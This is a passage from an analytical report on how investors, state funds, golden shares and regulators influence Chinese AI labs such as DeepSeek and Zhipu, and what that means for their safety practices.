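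|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | $95bn | Local government funds, Legend Capital, Meituan, Tencent | Founders' group, with about 30% |
| DeepSeek | $59bn | Tencent, CATL, national AI fund | Liang Wenfeng |
| Moonshot | $30bn | Alibaba, Tencent | Unclear |
| MiniMax | $18bn | Alibaba, Tencent, miHoYo | Class B shareholders |

The values come from Jiang (2026), *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. The comparison covers two listed companies and two private ones, whose values can't be checked on a stock exchange.

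### DeepSeek after it took outside money

DeepSeek began in 2023 as a project of High-Flyer, a hedge fund run by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek's research (Griessel, 2026, *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?*). For three years, DeepSeek had no outside investors who could press it to move faster or slower.

That changed in June 2026, when DeepSeek raised about RMB 50 billion. Jiang reported that Liang personally put in about RMB 20 billion of it. According to one of Jiang's sources, Liang told investors that DeepSeek wanted to do "anything relevant to enhance the intelligence" of its models and nothing else.

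The other investors accepted unusually weak terms. They had to put their money into an entity that Liang held, give up their voting rights and keep their shares for five years unless DeepSeek listed sooner. Only the national AI fund was exempt, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of an article in The Information.

Tencent invested RMB 10 billion, which would buy about 2.5% of DeepSeek at the round's valuation, and got no votes. The national fund invested RMB 1 billion, for about 0.25%, and didn't have to give up its votes. A stake that small can't decide an ordinary shareholder vote, but the state got better voting terms than Tencent, which paid ten times as much. This suggests that the state's bargaining power came from something other than money.

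DeepSeek raised another RMB 105.5 billion (about $15.8 billion) in October. State investors supplied about 27% of it, compared with 2% of the first round. They included China Mobile, China Telecom and the insurer China Life. 智东西 doesn't report whether these investors received voting rights.

DeepSeek needed so much money partly because of the cost of chips. During the four months of fundraising, the price in China of a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips rose from about RMB 15 million to RMB 19 million, more than five times the price in most other countries. DeepSeek doubled the size of the round partway through, both because of this cost and to prepare for a possible crash in AI investment. Its founder, who had kept outside investors away for three years, now needed many of them, but so many wanted to invest that none was in a strong position to make demands.

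### What Chinese investors want from labs

Beijing mainly wants China to depend less on foreign technology. Under the State Council's rules, venture funds are supposed to help solve "chokepoint" problems, where China relies on technology that other countries could cut off. A fund with that goal would want a lab to catch up with American rivals quickly. It might also want the lab to use Chinese chips, which could slow the lab down if they were worse than Nvidia's.

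Local governments want jobs, tax revenue and a reputation for technology, and they can get all three from a new office whether or not the lab tests its models well. Alibaba sells computing power, so a lab is a customer as well as an investment, as it is for Microsoft or Amazon. Some of DeepSeek's new investors, including the memory maker CXMT and the state-owned chipmaker SMIC, also have products to sell.

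In theory, a national government should be the most careful investor. It resembles a universal owner because it bears losses from harm anywhere in the country's economy. It also has reasons to consider deaths and unrest that would never affect a share price. In the earlier example of a release decision, it would want the lab to finish its tests even if the chance of disaster were fairly low.

Two things weaken this argument. A government that sees AI as a contest with another country may value winning far more than the lab's extra profit. And the people who manage its money would bear only a small share of the harm a disaster did to the country. A manager in Xiamen whose next contract depends on bringing projects to the city has little reason to ask about risks to the rest of China.

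### Power that needs no shares

The Chinese state can control labs without investing in them. Since August 2023, companies that offer certain generative AI services to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The government can also order a company to correct or suspend a service, and founders cannot use their voting power to block the order, even if their shares carry ten votes each.

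Regulators can affect a lab's funding too. In June 2026 Zhipu, then formally called Knowledge Atlas Technology, proposed selling shares in Shanghai. The sale needed approval from shareholders and China's securities regulator.

This makes it hard to tell what the state gains by owning shares. If a lab with a government shareholder delays a model, its managers may be responding to the shareholder, to the regulator or to their own guess about what officials want. The last two would also influence a lab without government shareholders.

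Special management shares, often called "golden shares", combine ownership with political control. The state buys a small stake, typically about 1%, and receives rights that an ordinary 1% shareholder wouldn't have, such as a board seat or a veto over certain decisions. In the best-known case, a company owned by three state bodies bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary in April 2021 and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. ByteDance owns TikTok and now trains large AI models. The stake was in the subsidiary that held important Chinese licences, not in ByteDance's parent company.

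A regulator usually sees a product when a company submits it or after the public starts using it, but a director can ask about it much earlier. This could help safety if the director understood and cared about dangerous capabilities, but the state has used golden shares mainly at companies that publish news, videos and social media posts. The national AI fund's exemption at DeepSeek lets it keep ordinary votes but, unlike a golden share, doesn't give it a special veto.

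### How this differs from the American cases

Investors influence Chinese and American labs through some of the same means. Alibaba, like Google at Anthropic, sells MiniMax computing power and owns a large stake with few or no votes. Zhipu's buyback clause, like OpenAI's convertible notes, made missing a deadline expensive. Liang, like Anthropic's founders, took investors' money without giving them control. The biggest difference is that a Chinese lab may have the same government as investor, customer and regulator. Unlike officials in Daxing, the attorneys general who changed OpenAI's restructuring owned no shares in the lab and had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. American officials have other ways to press a lab, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed, but Anthropic could challenge them in court and won part of its case, which would be much harder for a Chinese lab.

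### Preventing severe harm

China's security assessments deal largely with illegal or politically forbidden content, discrimination and false information. Controlling what a chatbot says about politics is different from preventing a model from helping someone build a weapon or from escaping human control. A model could pass the assessments and still be dangerous in the hands of a skilled hacker.

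The investment terms described above don't cover severe harm either. The State Council's instructions on risk deal with corruption, improper transactions, hidden government debt and false accounts. Zhipu's early investors had rights over its budget, its directors and their own money, and DeepSeek's investors agreed to terms on voting and when they could sell. An official or shareholder may still have raised catastrophic risks privately.

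In May 2024 the Chinese lab Zhipu joined OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies in signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Signatories promised to set thresholds for severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The governments that organised the summit asked for these commitments, so Zhipu's signature is weak evidence of its shareholders' influence.

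In the Future of Life Institute's safety index of December 2025, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba each scored about 1 out of 4, close to Meta and xAI. At that time Zhipu had dozens of investors, including local governments, Alibaba was a listed company, and DeepSeek had only its founder's money. If outside investors were the main cause of weak safety practices, DeepSeek should have scored noticeably higher than the other two. The index partly measures how much a company publishes, and three labs are too few to rule anything out. But the similar scores suggest that something the three labs share, such as their competitors, regulators or disclosure habits, matters more than who owns them.
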